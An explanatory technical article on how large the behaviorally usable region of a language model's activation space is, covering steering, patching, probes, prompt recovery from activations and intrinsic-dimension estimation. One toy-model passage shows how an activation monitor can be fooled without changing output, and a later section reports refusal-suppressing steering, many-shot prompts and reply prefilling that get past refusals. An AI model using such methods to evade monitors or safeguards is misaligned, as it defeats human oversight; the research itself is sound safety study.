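# How large is the behaviorally usable region of a language model's activation space?

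## What is an activation space, and in what senses can part of it be usable?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. While it processes a text, each of its layers holds a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation for every word or word fragment. A layer's activation space contains every vector the layer could hold, whether or not any text produces it. The number of dimensions of this space, d, is how many numbers each vector contains. It is 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, two open models that Sarkar and Deka studied in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026).

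Activations from natural text occupy only part of this space, and only some changes to an activation alter what the model goes on to write. People who interpret, edit or monitor activations therefore want to know how large the usable part is. But "usable" has several meanings, and the measured size depends heavily on which one a researcher picks. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, calls the question of how many dimensions a model uses "ill-posed until one names a functional", meaning that one must first specify what the dimensions have to preserve.

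### The residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (256,000 of them in Gemma-2-2B), and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 26 in Gemma-2-2B and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the current and earlier token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, the vector at a given position after layer n is a sum:

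hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ are the attention and feed-forward updates of layer k. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, then turns the scores into probabilities, which form the output distribution over next tokens.

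A direction in activation space is a vector v of length 1. The reading of an activation h along v is the dot product v·h, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that the individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. So if something in the residual stream represents "this text is in French", it is more likely to be a direction that mixes many coordinates than a single coordinate. Length probably matters less than direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that normalization, a rescaling step inside the model, keeps the lengths of activations in a narrow band, so activations vary mostly in direction.

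### Three things researchers do with activations

Steering changes activations during a run in order to change behavior. The usual rule is h ← h + αv, where h is the activation, v is a fixed steering vector (here of any length) and α is the strength. An early example, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), subtracted the model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the difference to get more positive text. A common method now averages activations over many prompts on each side before subtracting. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) notes that the intended behavior does not appear when the strength is too low, and that the model's performance collapses when it is too high.

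Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one piece of the activations with its saved counterpart. If the probability of "Paris" goes up, that piece carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every piece of interest. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment doesn't identify parts of the model that handle English or grammar.

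A linear probe reads activations without changing them. It computes a score w·h + b from an activation h, with the weights w and offset b learned from labeled examples, and classifies the input as positive when the score passes a threshold. For a whole text, the probe may average its scores over tokens. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes the residual stream as the standard place to attach a probe. A probe used to monitor a model in use is called an activation monitor, and it adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models to detect misuse for cyberattacks.

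### Five senses of "usable"

Fix one layer. Write h(s) for the activation at the last token of a text s, and P(h′) for the output distribution when h′ takes the place of h(s) and the rest of the run goes on as before. (Attention looks only backward, so an activation in the middle of a text is also the last activation of a shorter text, and nothing is lost by considering last tokens only.)

The reachable set is R = {h(s) : s is a text the model can take as input}. It consists of separate points, at most one for each text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, stress that R has only countably many points in a continuous space.

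The occupied region O is where natural activations concentrate. One way to define it exactly is to draw texts s from some collection and count a point h′ as occupied if h(s) falls within a distance r of h′ with probability at least δ. The region then unavoidably depends on the collection, r and δ, so two researchers with different text collections may legitimately disagree about what is occupied.

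A direction v is active at an activation h if a small step along v changes the output. This means Jv ≠ 0, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Sarkar and Deka call a direction with Jv = 0 "causally inert". Exact zeros are rare in practice, so researchers set a cutoff.

Defining the tolerated region requires a measure of how much two output distributions differ. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), which is zero when q matches p and grows as q gives less probability to the tokens t that p favors. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The tolerated region around h is then T = {h′ : KL(P(h)‖P(h′)) ≤ ε} for a stated ε.

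Controllability is the model's ability to influence its own activations. A direction v is controllable if the average of v·h is clearly higher when the context asks for a high reading than when it asks for a low one. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing models sentences labeled with the models' own readings along a hidden axis, then asking for a given label. They measured the gap between the two averages in standard deviations and concluded that the controllable directions span far fewer dimensions than the full space.

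These are five different quantities, and the clearest evidence concerns occupied and active directions. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with d = 768, Quemy pushed final-layer activations by 5% of their typical length. Along the eight directions in which natural activations vary most, the push moved the output by 0.12 nats on average. It moved the output by 0.56 nats along eight random directions and by 6.0 nats along eight directions picked for their effect on the output. So activations can vary widely along directions that barely affect the output. The mismatch varies by model, and at the final layer of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy also examined, the high-variance directions and the influential ones roughly coincided.

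The other differences between these senses follow from the definitions. A tolerated activation need not be reachable. The output varies continuously with the activation, so every point in some ball around h is tolerated, but text produces only scattered points in that ball. A reachable activation need not be occupied, because a string of random tokens produces a vector that may be far from any that ordinary writing produces. A derivative describes only the immediate neighborhood of h, so a short step along an active direction can stay within ε, and a long step along an inactive one can leave the tolerated region.

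Controllability implies reachability, because an instruction is itself text, so any activation the model produces by following one is reachable. The reverse does not hold, since some text may produce a high reading along v even though no request for a high reading works. A controllable direction may also have no effect on the output.

"Size" is just as ambiguous. A dimension count gives the number of independent ways to move, while a radius gives the distance one can move before something changes. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures a kind of radius by rotating an activation toward a chosen direction and recording the smallest angle at which the response of later layers passes a threshold. Volume is the most literal measure but usually the least helpful. A flat sheet has zero volume in three dimensions, however wide it is. In 4,096 dimensions, a ball's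 volume grows with the 4,096th power of its radius, so shrinking the radius by 1% leaves about a billionth of a billionth of the volume.

### A toy model in three dimensions

Suppose d = 3 and every natural activation lies on the unit circle in the x–y plane, so it has the form (cos θ, sin θ, 0). The model outputs one of two tokens, A or B. Its later layers use only x, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

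The occupied set has dimension 1, because the single number θ locates any point on it. Its linear span, the smallest flat space through the origin that contains it, is the x–y plane and has dimension 2. The only active direction is x, and y and z make up the behavioral null space. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for changes that leave the output the same for every input considered. If the model accepts only a thousand different texts, the reachable set is at most a thousand dots on the circle and has dimension 0.

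| Activation (x, y, z) | On the circle? | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | yes | 0.65 |
| (0.6, −0.8, 0) | yes | 0.65 |
| (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | yes | 0.35 |
| (0.6, 0, 0) | no | 0.65 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 5) | no | 0.65 |

If an activation starts at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and y is set to 0, it leaves the circle but the output does not change. For ε = 0.01 nats, the tolerated region around the starting point is the slab where x lies between about 0.31 and 0.90 and y and z can take any value. The size of this slab can correctly be given as its dimension (3), its volume (infinite), or the radius of the largest ball centered at the starting point that fits inside it (only 0.29).

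Patching can also produce a point off the circle. Taking x from (1, 0, 0) and y from (0, 1, 0), both natural, gives (1, 1, 0), which is √2 from the center. Grant and colleagues prove the same for a filled disc. They extend the result to every shape except boxes aligned with the coordinate axes, showing that swapping coordinates between enough natural points will produce some points outside the shape.

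Real models differ from this picture in at least two ways, one of which is normalization. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes directions that account for a substantial part of the residual stream's length but have hardly any direct effect through the unembedding. They still affect the output indirectly. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) explains that writing along such directions makes the vector longer, so the final normalization scales everything down and flattens the output distribution. If the toy model divided each activation by its length before reading x, then (0.6, 0.8, 5) would give A a probability of 0.53, and z would no longer be null.

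In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. But in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked at where activations from natural text fall around such a circle in Llama-3.1-8B, and found seven clusters with almost nothing between them. A smooth curve drawn through the clusters therefore includes points that the model may never use.

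If a monitor on the toy model reads x, its reading cannot change unless the probability of A also changes. Suppose instead that it reads y, and that harmful requests land on the upper half of the circle and harmless ones on the lower half. The monitor then separates them perfectly, even though (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) lead to the same output. If the model can shift θ from 53° to −53° on request, y is controllable, and this shift flips the monitor's verdict without changing the output. A monitor on z always reads 0 on natural text, so it cannot distinguish one natural input from another, but any other reading means that someone has edited the activation. The edited point (0.6, 0, 0) would get past all three monitors because each coordinate has an ordinary value by itself. Only a check on x and y together would catch it, because x² + y² is 0.36 at that point and 1 on the circle.

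An activation monitor is useful only while its reading tracks the behavior it is meant to detect. How much can a real model, or someone editing its activations, change the reading without changing the behavior?

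## Which activations can text produce?

Someone who can only type prompts can produce only activations in the reachable set, while someone who edits activations directly can also produce activations outside it. Different prompts almost always produce different activations, and adding a steering vector almost always produces an activation that no prompt produces. Both results are theorems about exact equality between vectors of real numbers, which limits what they imply about behavior.

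### Different prompts give different activations

A function is injective if it never maps two inputs to the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, no two prompts give a transformer the same final activation at the last token. This is true even though normalization discards a vector's length and attention blends many positions into one. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite context window, smooth components, and initial parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. The result still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

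To see why, fix two different prompts s and s′ and let the model's parameters θ vary. The squared distance between the two activations is

D(θ) = ‖h(s; θ) − h(s′; θ)‖²

and it is zero exactly when the prompts collide. Each component of the transformer is real-analytic, meaning that around every point it equals its own Taylor series. Combinations of such functions are real-analytic too, and so is D. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a line in a plane. So it is enough to find one parameter setting at which D is not zero.

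For example, suppose a model's only parameters are a and b, the embeddings of its two tokens, and its activation is the embedding itself. Then D = (a − b)², and the tokens collide only on the line a = b. A point chosen at random in the plane has probability 0 of landing on that line.

Nikolaou and colleagues construct the separating setting for a real transformer by hand. If two prompts end in different tokens, the construction switches off everything except the embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier, it sets one attention head to copy the first mismatched token to the last position. A finite context window allows only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their collision sets still has measure zero. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step is also a real-analytic function of the parameters and cannot move a positive share of the possible starting points into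 a set of measure zero. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the argument to every layer and noted that it does not cover clipping or low-precision updates, both common in real training.

The theorem's probability is over the random starting parameters, so it does not guarantee that any particular trained model is free of collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for them. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. For GPT-2 small and Gemma-3-1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model. They again found none.

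If no two prompts share an activation, an activation identifies its prompt. SipIt, an algorithm by the same researchers, recovers the prompt in practice from one layer's activations at every position. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, fixes that token, then moves to the next position. Because each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, a prompt of T tokens takes at most T·|V| trials, where |V| is the vocabulary size, instead of |V|^T. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 small, SipIt recovered every token. It used gradients to choose which tokens to try first and took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour for random guessing. Anyone who obtains a model's stored activations can therefore recover the user's text.

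### Steering produces activations that no prompt gives

Mishra and colleagues applied the same method to steering. They asked whether, if a researcher adds a vector v to the activations at every position of a prompt s, another prompt s′ could produce one of the resulting activations without steering. The squared distance between the steered activation from s and the unsteered activation from s′ is again a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, so one parameter setting with a nonzero distance is enough to show that the distance is nonzero for almost all settings.

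For a random v, this follows almost immediately, because setting v = 0 gives back D. Practical steering vectors are not random. They are usually the difference between average activations over two sets of prompts, which also depends on θ. That difference is real-analytic in θ too, so the argument still works given a suitable parameter setting, which Mishra and colleagues construct. Their construction assumes that, within each set, no position has the same token in every prompt. Taken literally, this assumption fails for chat models, whose prompts all begin with the same formatting tokens. The result probably still holds, because whatever the two sets have in common cancels in the subtraction.

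Their third theorem allows a vector chosen to cause a collision: the difference between an activation of s′ and one of s. Adding this vector to that activation of s gives the activation of s′ exactly, but adding it at the next position almost surely does not give the next activation of s′. This result depends on the vector staying fixed, because an editor who can choose a new vector for each position can reproduce another prompt's activations exactly at every position.

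Mishra and colleagues tested the claim on three small chat models: Gemma-3-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and one that induces an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. On natural activations, SipIt recovered the prompts, and the correct token's activation was at a distance of about 0 from the target. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token produced an activation close to the steered one. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and running it gave ordinary, unsteered behavior.

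The failure at the first token is weak evidence, because almost any edit would cause it. Steering at a single layer leaves the layers below unchanged, so the steered activations at that layer are the prompt's natural activations plus αv. The first position has only one natural activation for each token in the vocabulary, and a shifted activation is very unlikely to match one of them exactly. The return of the original prompt is more informative, because it means that steering strong enough to change behavior usually leaves an activation closer to its starting point than to the activation of any other token.

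SipIt also assumes that s′ has the same length as s. To try longer prompts, the researchers placed between 1 and 64 examples of harmful questions with compliant answers before the test question. In the Llama model, 32 to 64 examples were enough to get past refusals, as steering does. But the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, and were closest with no examples. In the other two models, the distance also grew, but only slightly.

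The distances don't establish Mishra and colleagues' inference that many-shot prompts and steering work by different mechanisms. A long prefix changes an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the straight-line distance includes all of them, even changes along directions that barely affect the output. So two activations could match in whatever controls refusal and still be far apart.

### Exact matches and near ones

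The reachable set has measure zero because it is countable, but a countable set can still come arbitrarily close to every point. For example, the fractions are countable, and a random real number is a fraction with probability 0, yet there is a fraction within a billionth of any number. So the steering theorems exclude exact matches but leave open whether some prompt comes very close, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. The theorems apply equally to a steering strength of 10⁻⁹, which would have no visible effect, and to one that turns refusals into answers.

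*Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Ma, Xu and Cai, 2025) proves, in an artificial setting, that a single-layer transformer with fixed parameters and a finite vocabulary can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired when only its context varies. The proof requires contexts of unlimited length and suitable positional encodings (vectors that mark each token's place). Without positional encodings, the network cannot do this. A real model has a finite context window, so the set of activations that text can produce is finite and always leaves gaps. The steering theorems don't determine how wide those gaps are.

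The gaps exist only because tokens are discrete. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a transformer can produce any activation if its input can be arbitrary vectors instead of token embeddings. A pre-norm layer computes g(x) = x + f(N(x)), where N is the normalization and f is the rest of the layer. Since N bounds the input of f, the output of f is bounded too. To produce a target y, the layer needs an input x that satisfies x = y − f(N(x)). The right-hand side is continuous and maps a large enough ball into itself, so such an x exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

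Natural activations can also lie extremely close together. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain pairs of different prompts give last-token activations that converge as the prompts get longer. In Gemma 7B, the paper compares two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other, and the difference between their activations approached the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. The activations need not be identical, but if the difference is too small for the model to resolve, it cannot answer the two prompts differently.

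### Counting with sixteen-bit numbers

Computers store activations with finite precision. If each coordinate takes 16 bits, an activation with 4,096 coordinates takes 65,536 bits and has at most 2^65,536 possible values. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000, about the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, carries log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens than possible activations, so at least two of these prompts must produce the same last-token activation. Current models accept much longer prompts.

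Rounding breaks the assumptions of the injectivity theorem, so this doesn't contradict it. A rounded function is constant over whole intervals, so the difference between two rounded activations can be zero on a region with positive volume. Injectivity is a property of an idealized model, and it fails at long lengths for the 16-bit vectors that a real model stores. However, the count doesn't identify any particular collision, and nearly all strings of 3,863 tokens are gibberish. Meaningful text carries far fewer than 17 bits per token, so the count implies a collision between two meaningful prompts only at much greater lengths. The count isn't a problem for SipIt either, since SipIt receives a new 65,536-bit vector for every 17-bit token.

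Coarser rounding makes collisions easier to find, but only if it applies to the activations themselves. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded models' weights to 4 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

The effect on the steering theorems is larger. "Measure zero" is no longer useful when there are finitely many vectors and each can have positive probability, so a count that depends on prompt length has to replace it. Suppose a layer's activations lie in a ball of radius r. With N prompts, balls of radius ε around their activations cover at most N·(ε/r)^4,096 of the radius-r ball's volume, so some point in it must lie at least r·N^(−1/4,096) from every reachable activation.

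| Longest prompt, in tokens | Largest possible share of 16-bit vectors reached | Smallest possible value of the widest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2^−65,366 | 97% of r |
| 240 | 2^−61,464 | 50% of r |
| 1,000 | 2^−48,570 | 6% of r |
| 3,863 | no limit from counting | 0.0015% of r |

For prompts of ordinary length, an exact match is practically impossible unless someone designs the vector to match, and the ball must contain wide gaps. Steered activations may not land in those gaps, since steering starts from a natural activation. With prompts of several thousand tokens, the counting argument no longer rules out a near match anywhere in the ball. The true gaps are probably much wider than the minimums from counting in most of the ball, because natural activations concentrate in part of it.

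### From activations to behavior

Mishra and colleagues write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". In the idealized model, no real prompt produces the steered activations, but that doesn't mean no prompt can produce the steered output. Every reachable activation is surrounded by unreachable ones that give nearly the same output, and very different activations can lead to the same text. When the researchers put a steered answer into the prompt and asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to copy it, the model did so word for word, but its activations did not match the steered ones.

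Finding text that produces a chosen token is much easier than finding text that produces a chosen activation vector, because many activations make the same token the most likely one. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for up to ten tokens that, when added before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen next token the model's top prediction. They succeeded at least 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model rated most likely. Adding four tokens or fewer was enough to make some of the least likely tokens the top prediction.

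*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite-precision counting argument to show that, for any prompt length, some sufficiently long outputs are inaccessible even if the input vectors can be chosen freely. The output length at which this must happen is proportional to the prompt length. This limit matters for tasks like copying a long random string exactly, but much less for whether a model will comply with a harmful request, because many different answers would count as compliance.

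Experiments on refusal show that success at steering is a poor predictor of success with text. Mishra and colleagues forced replies to 572 harmful requests to begin with the word "Here", which requires an interface that lets the user start the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 40% to 98%, close to the 100% they got by steering. In a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that developers had trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, "Here" never worked, while steering still worked 91% of the time. Steering therefore found a weakness in the second model that this attack did not, though other prompts might still work on that model.

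A more useful comparison would treat prompts as a form of steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) expresses the effect of an added instruction as a change Δ to the activations of the response tokens. Unlike the usual steering vector αv, Δ can differ from token to token, and text can produce the resulting activation because a prompt did. One could then measure how close Δ comes to αv for the best available prompt, and whether the remaining difference affects the output. Without this measurement, a steering result doesn't show whether users could get the same behavior through prompts alone.

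## How is the dimension of a cloud of activations estimated?

Text produces only separate points in activation space, and a set of separate points has dimension 0. But at a coarser scale a dense row of points looks like a line, and the occupied region has a dimension in this sense. To estimate it, researchers run N texts through a model, keep one activation per text from a chosen layer, and ask how many coordinates they need to describe the cloud. The answer always depends on scale or on some assumption about smoothness. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out that a one-dimensional curve can pass through every point of any finite dataset if it bends enough.

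### Linear measures

Principal component analysis (PCA) fits a flat space to the cloud. It starts from the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

where h̄ is the mean activation. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance of the cloud along one of them. Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and write pⱼ = λⱼ/(λ₁ + … + λ_d) for each direction's share of the total variance. There are three common ways to turn these shares into a dimension:

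- The variance threshold gives the smallest n for which p₁ + … + pₙ ≥ 0.9. Some researchers use 0.95 or 0.99 instead.
- The participation ratio is (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ², which equals 1/Σpⱼ².
- The effective rank is exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares.

If n directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, the participation ratio and the effective rank both equal n. With unequal variances, they can differ widely. Suppose one direction has variance 50 and fifty others have variance 1 each. The 90% threshold gives 41 dimensions, the effective rank is 14 and the participation ratio is 3.9. Another old rule, which counts the eigenvalues above 5% of the largest, gives 1. All four results are correct, but the measures treat small variances differently. For example, the participation ratio squares each direction's share of the variance, so small shares add little, while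 the 90% threshold counts every direction it includes as one dimension, whether its variance is 1 or 50.

A bigger problem is curvature. Consider the curve

h(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 50θ, sin 50θ)

with θ spread evenly around the circle. The single number θ locates any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. But every coordinate has variance 1/2 and no two coordinates are correlated, so all 100 eigenvalues are equal. The participation ratio and the effective rank are both 100, and the 90% threshold gives 90. With frequencies up to 2,048, the same kind of line would spread its variance evenly over all 4,096 dimensions of a typical activation space. Linear measures describe the flat space that holds the cloud, which is what someone compressing activations with a matrix needs to know, but it can be far larger than the number of ways to move within the cloud.

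A short enough piece of a curve is nearly straight, so one remedy is to run PCA separately on each point's nearest neighbors. This still requires a rule for deciding how many directions to count. Binnie and colleagues applied eight rules, at their default settings, to neighborhoods of 80 points in a 20-dimensional Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction. The rules' average estimates ranged from 1.0 to 20.0. Local PCA can also find no more than k directions from k neighbors.

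### Two neighbors

Nearest-neighbor estimators use only distances between points. The simplest is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each activation h, it uses the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest neighbors.

Suppose that around h the cloud has m dimensions (d is already taken by the activation space) and constant density. The volume of a ball of radius r is then proportional to r^m. Once r₂ is known, the nearest neighbor is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/x of h is therefore the ratio of two volumes, (r₂/x)^m / r₂^m = x^(−m). In terms of the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, this means

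P(μ ≤ x) = 1 − x^(−m), for x ≥ 1.

The density cancels, so the same formula holds in crowded and sparse parts of the cloud. On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbor more than twice as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, about one point in a million does.

To get an estimate, differentiate the formula, which gives μ the probability density m·μ^(−m−1). If the ratios at different points are independent, the log-likelihood of all N of them is N ln m − (m + 1) Σ ln μᵢ. It is largest where N/m = Σ ln μᵢ, so the estimate is

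m̂ = N / Σ ln μᵢ

or one divided by the average of ln μ. If that average is 0.05, the estimate is 20, and the second neighbor is typically only a few percent farther away than the first. An average of 0.04 would give 25. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, show that replacing N with N − 1 removes a slight bias, and that the standard error is about m/√N. With 10,000 activations and m = 20 this is only 0.2, so a serious error in the estimate probably comes from a failed assumption and not from chance.

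Facco and colleagues used a line fit instead of this formula. Taking logarithms gives −ln(1 − P(μ ≤ x)) = m ln x, so they plotted the observed values of the left side against ln μ and estimated m as the slope of the best-fit line through the origin. They discarded the largest 10% of the ratios because isolated points can produce very large ratios. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the fit gave 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. On a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it gave 2.01 either way.

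The method fails on exact duplicates because r₁ = 0 leaves μ undefined. Different prompts almost never produce the same activation, so removing repeated texts is usually enough.

### More neighbors

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel had published a related estimator in 2004 that uses the k nearest neighbors. Given the distance r_k to the kth neighbor, the other k − 1 are equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of that radius, so by the argument above each ln(r_k/r_j) averages 1/m. The estimate at a point h is

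m̂ₖ(h) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ ln(r_k/r_j) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

Levina and Bickel took the plain average of these local estimates over all points. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani argued for pooling the points by averaging the bracketed quantities first and then inverting, which gives the harmonic mean of the local estimates. Two points with local estimates of 10 and 30 then give 15, not 20. The choice matters most for small k, because a few points with nearly equal neighbor distances have very large local estimates. At k = 2, the plain average has no finite expected value, and the pooled version is the TwoNN formula. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, use the pooled version on activations from models working through math problems.

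GRIDE, the Generalized Ratios Intrinsic Dimension Estimator, comes from Denti and colleagues. It compares two neighbors that can both be far down the list, usually the (k/2)th and the kth. Doubling the number of points in a ball means doubling its volume, so for large k the ratio of the two distances should be close to 2^(1/m). A typical ratio of 1.035 again indicates about 20 dimensions. The exact probability density of the ratio x, with n₁ = k/2 and n₂ = k, is

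f(x) = m (x^m − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / [ x^((n₂−1)m+1) · B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) ]

where B is the beta function, a normalizing constant here. No simple formula gives the m that maximizes the likelihood, so a computer searches for it. Setting n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 recovers TwoNN.

### What the neighborhood scale changes

In both estimators, k sets how far from each point the calculation reaches. Small neighborhoods are the closest to flat and evenly dense, but noise also distorts the estimate most there. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three dimensions, then added a little Gaussian noise. The spiral itself is one-dimensional, since one number determines every coordinate, but TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2.99 because the noisy cloud is three-dimensional at the distance of the two nearest neighbors.

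Noise inflates the estimate more as the sample grows. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Subsets of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension, 2. In larger subsets, neighbors were closer together, so noise made up more of the distance between them and the estimate rose.

A larger k makes the estimate less sensitive to noise and reduces random error, but it takes in more curvature and more variation in density. The usual compromise is to try many values of k and look for a plateau where the estimate barely changes, as *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) does by eye. A plateau shows that the cloud has a stable dimension over some range of distances, though there may be other such ranges.

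In language models, k can also change which cloud the estimate describes. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) collected sets of 10,000 activations, each from the last word of a passage, and varied how many nouns the passages ended in. Activations for the same noun form a cluster, especially in early and middle layers. With 25 nouns there are 400 activations per noun, so a neighborhood of k = 128 can stay inside one noun's cluster, and the estimate then describes how context changes that noun's activation. With 2,500 nouns there are only 4 activations per noun, so the estimate at the same k describes how the nouns are arranged relative to each other. The switch begins when the number of activations per noun falls to k. The estimates for k from 16 to 512 fell on a single curve when plotted against k divided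 by the number of activations per noun.

This can reverse a comparison. At k = 128, nouns in ordinary text had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions, but prepositions had the higher estimate when both groups had 25 words with 400 samples each. The first comparison used more than 2,600 nouns and about 43 prepositions, so it was mostly between the layout of a whole vocabulary and the clusters of individual words.

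### What the estimates assume

All three nearest-neighbor methods have the same target, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) explain in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. It is the pointwise dimension, the limit of

ln P(an activation falls within r of h) / ln r

as r shrinks to 0. If the probability shrinks like r^m, the limit is m. No dataset reaches the limit, so the estimators assume that the cloud already behaves this way at the distances they use. The density must be roughly constant out to the kth neighbor, noise must be small compared with the distance to that neighbor, and there must be enough points for the neighborhood to be small compared with the bends and edges of the cloud. The likelihood formulas also treat the ratios at different points as independent, although nearby points share neighbors. Denti and colleagues report that removing the shared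 neighbors barely changes the results.

Having enough points is the hardest condition to meet. For N points in an m-dimensional cloud, the expected number of neighbors within distance r is proportional to N·r^m, so the typical distance to the nearest neighbor is proportional to N^(−1/m). Halving that distance takes 2^m times as many points, which is four times as many on a two-dimensional surface and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions.

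If 10,000 activations are spread evenly through a 20-dimensional ball, the one nearest the center is typically about 63% of the way to the edge. Reducing that to 32% would take about 10 billion activations. A neighborhood that reaches more than halfway to the edge isn't local, even though it holds only about a ten-thousandth of the ball's volume. Any bend in the cloud or change in density over that distance can distort the dimension estimate.

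Edges add to the problem. About 64% of a 20-dimensional ball's volume lies in the outer 5% of its radius, so most points are near the edge and have no neighbors on one side. This usually makes the estimate too low, and the shortfall grows with the true dimension. Binnie and colleagues ran the Levina–Bickel estimator with the best settings they found for each dataset. With 625 points, it gave 15.8 for a flat 20-dimensional set and 37.8 for a 70-dimensional cube. Increasing the sample to 5,000 points raised these estimates only to 17.0 and 43.2.

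For this reason, many researchers treat the estimates as lower bounds. That's safe only if noise is small, because noise raises the estimates. Even clean data can give estimates that are too high, as Binnie and colleagues often saw on sets of rotation matrices. A correction factor fitted to cubes would make those estimates worse. Schulte and Rügamer prove that comparisons of estimates between layers can also fail to follow the true dimension.

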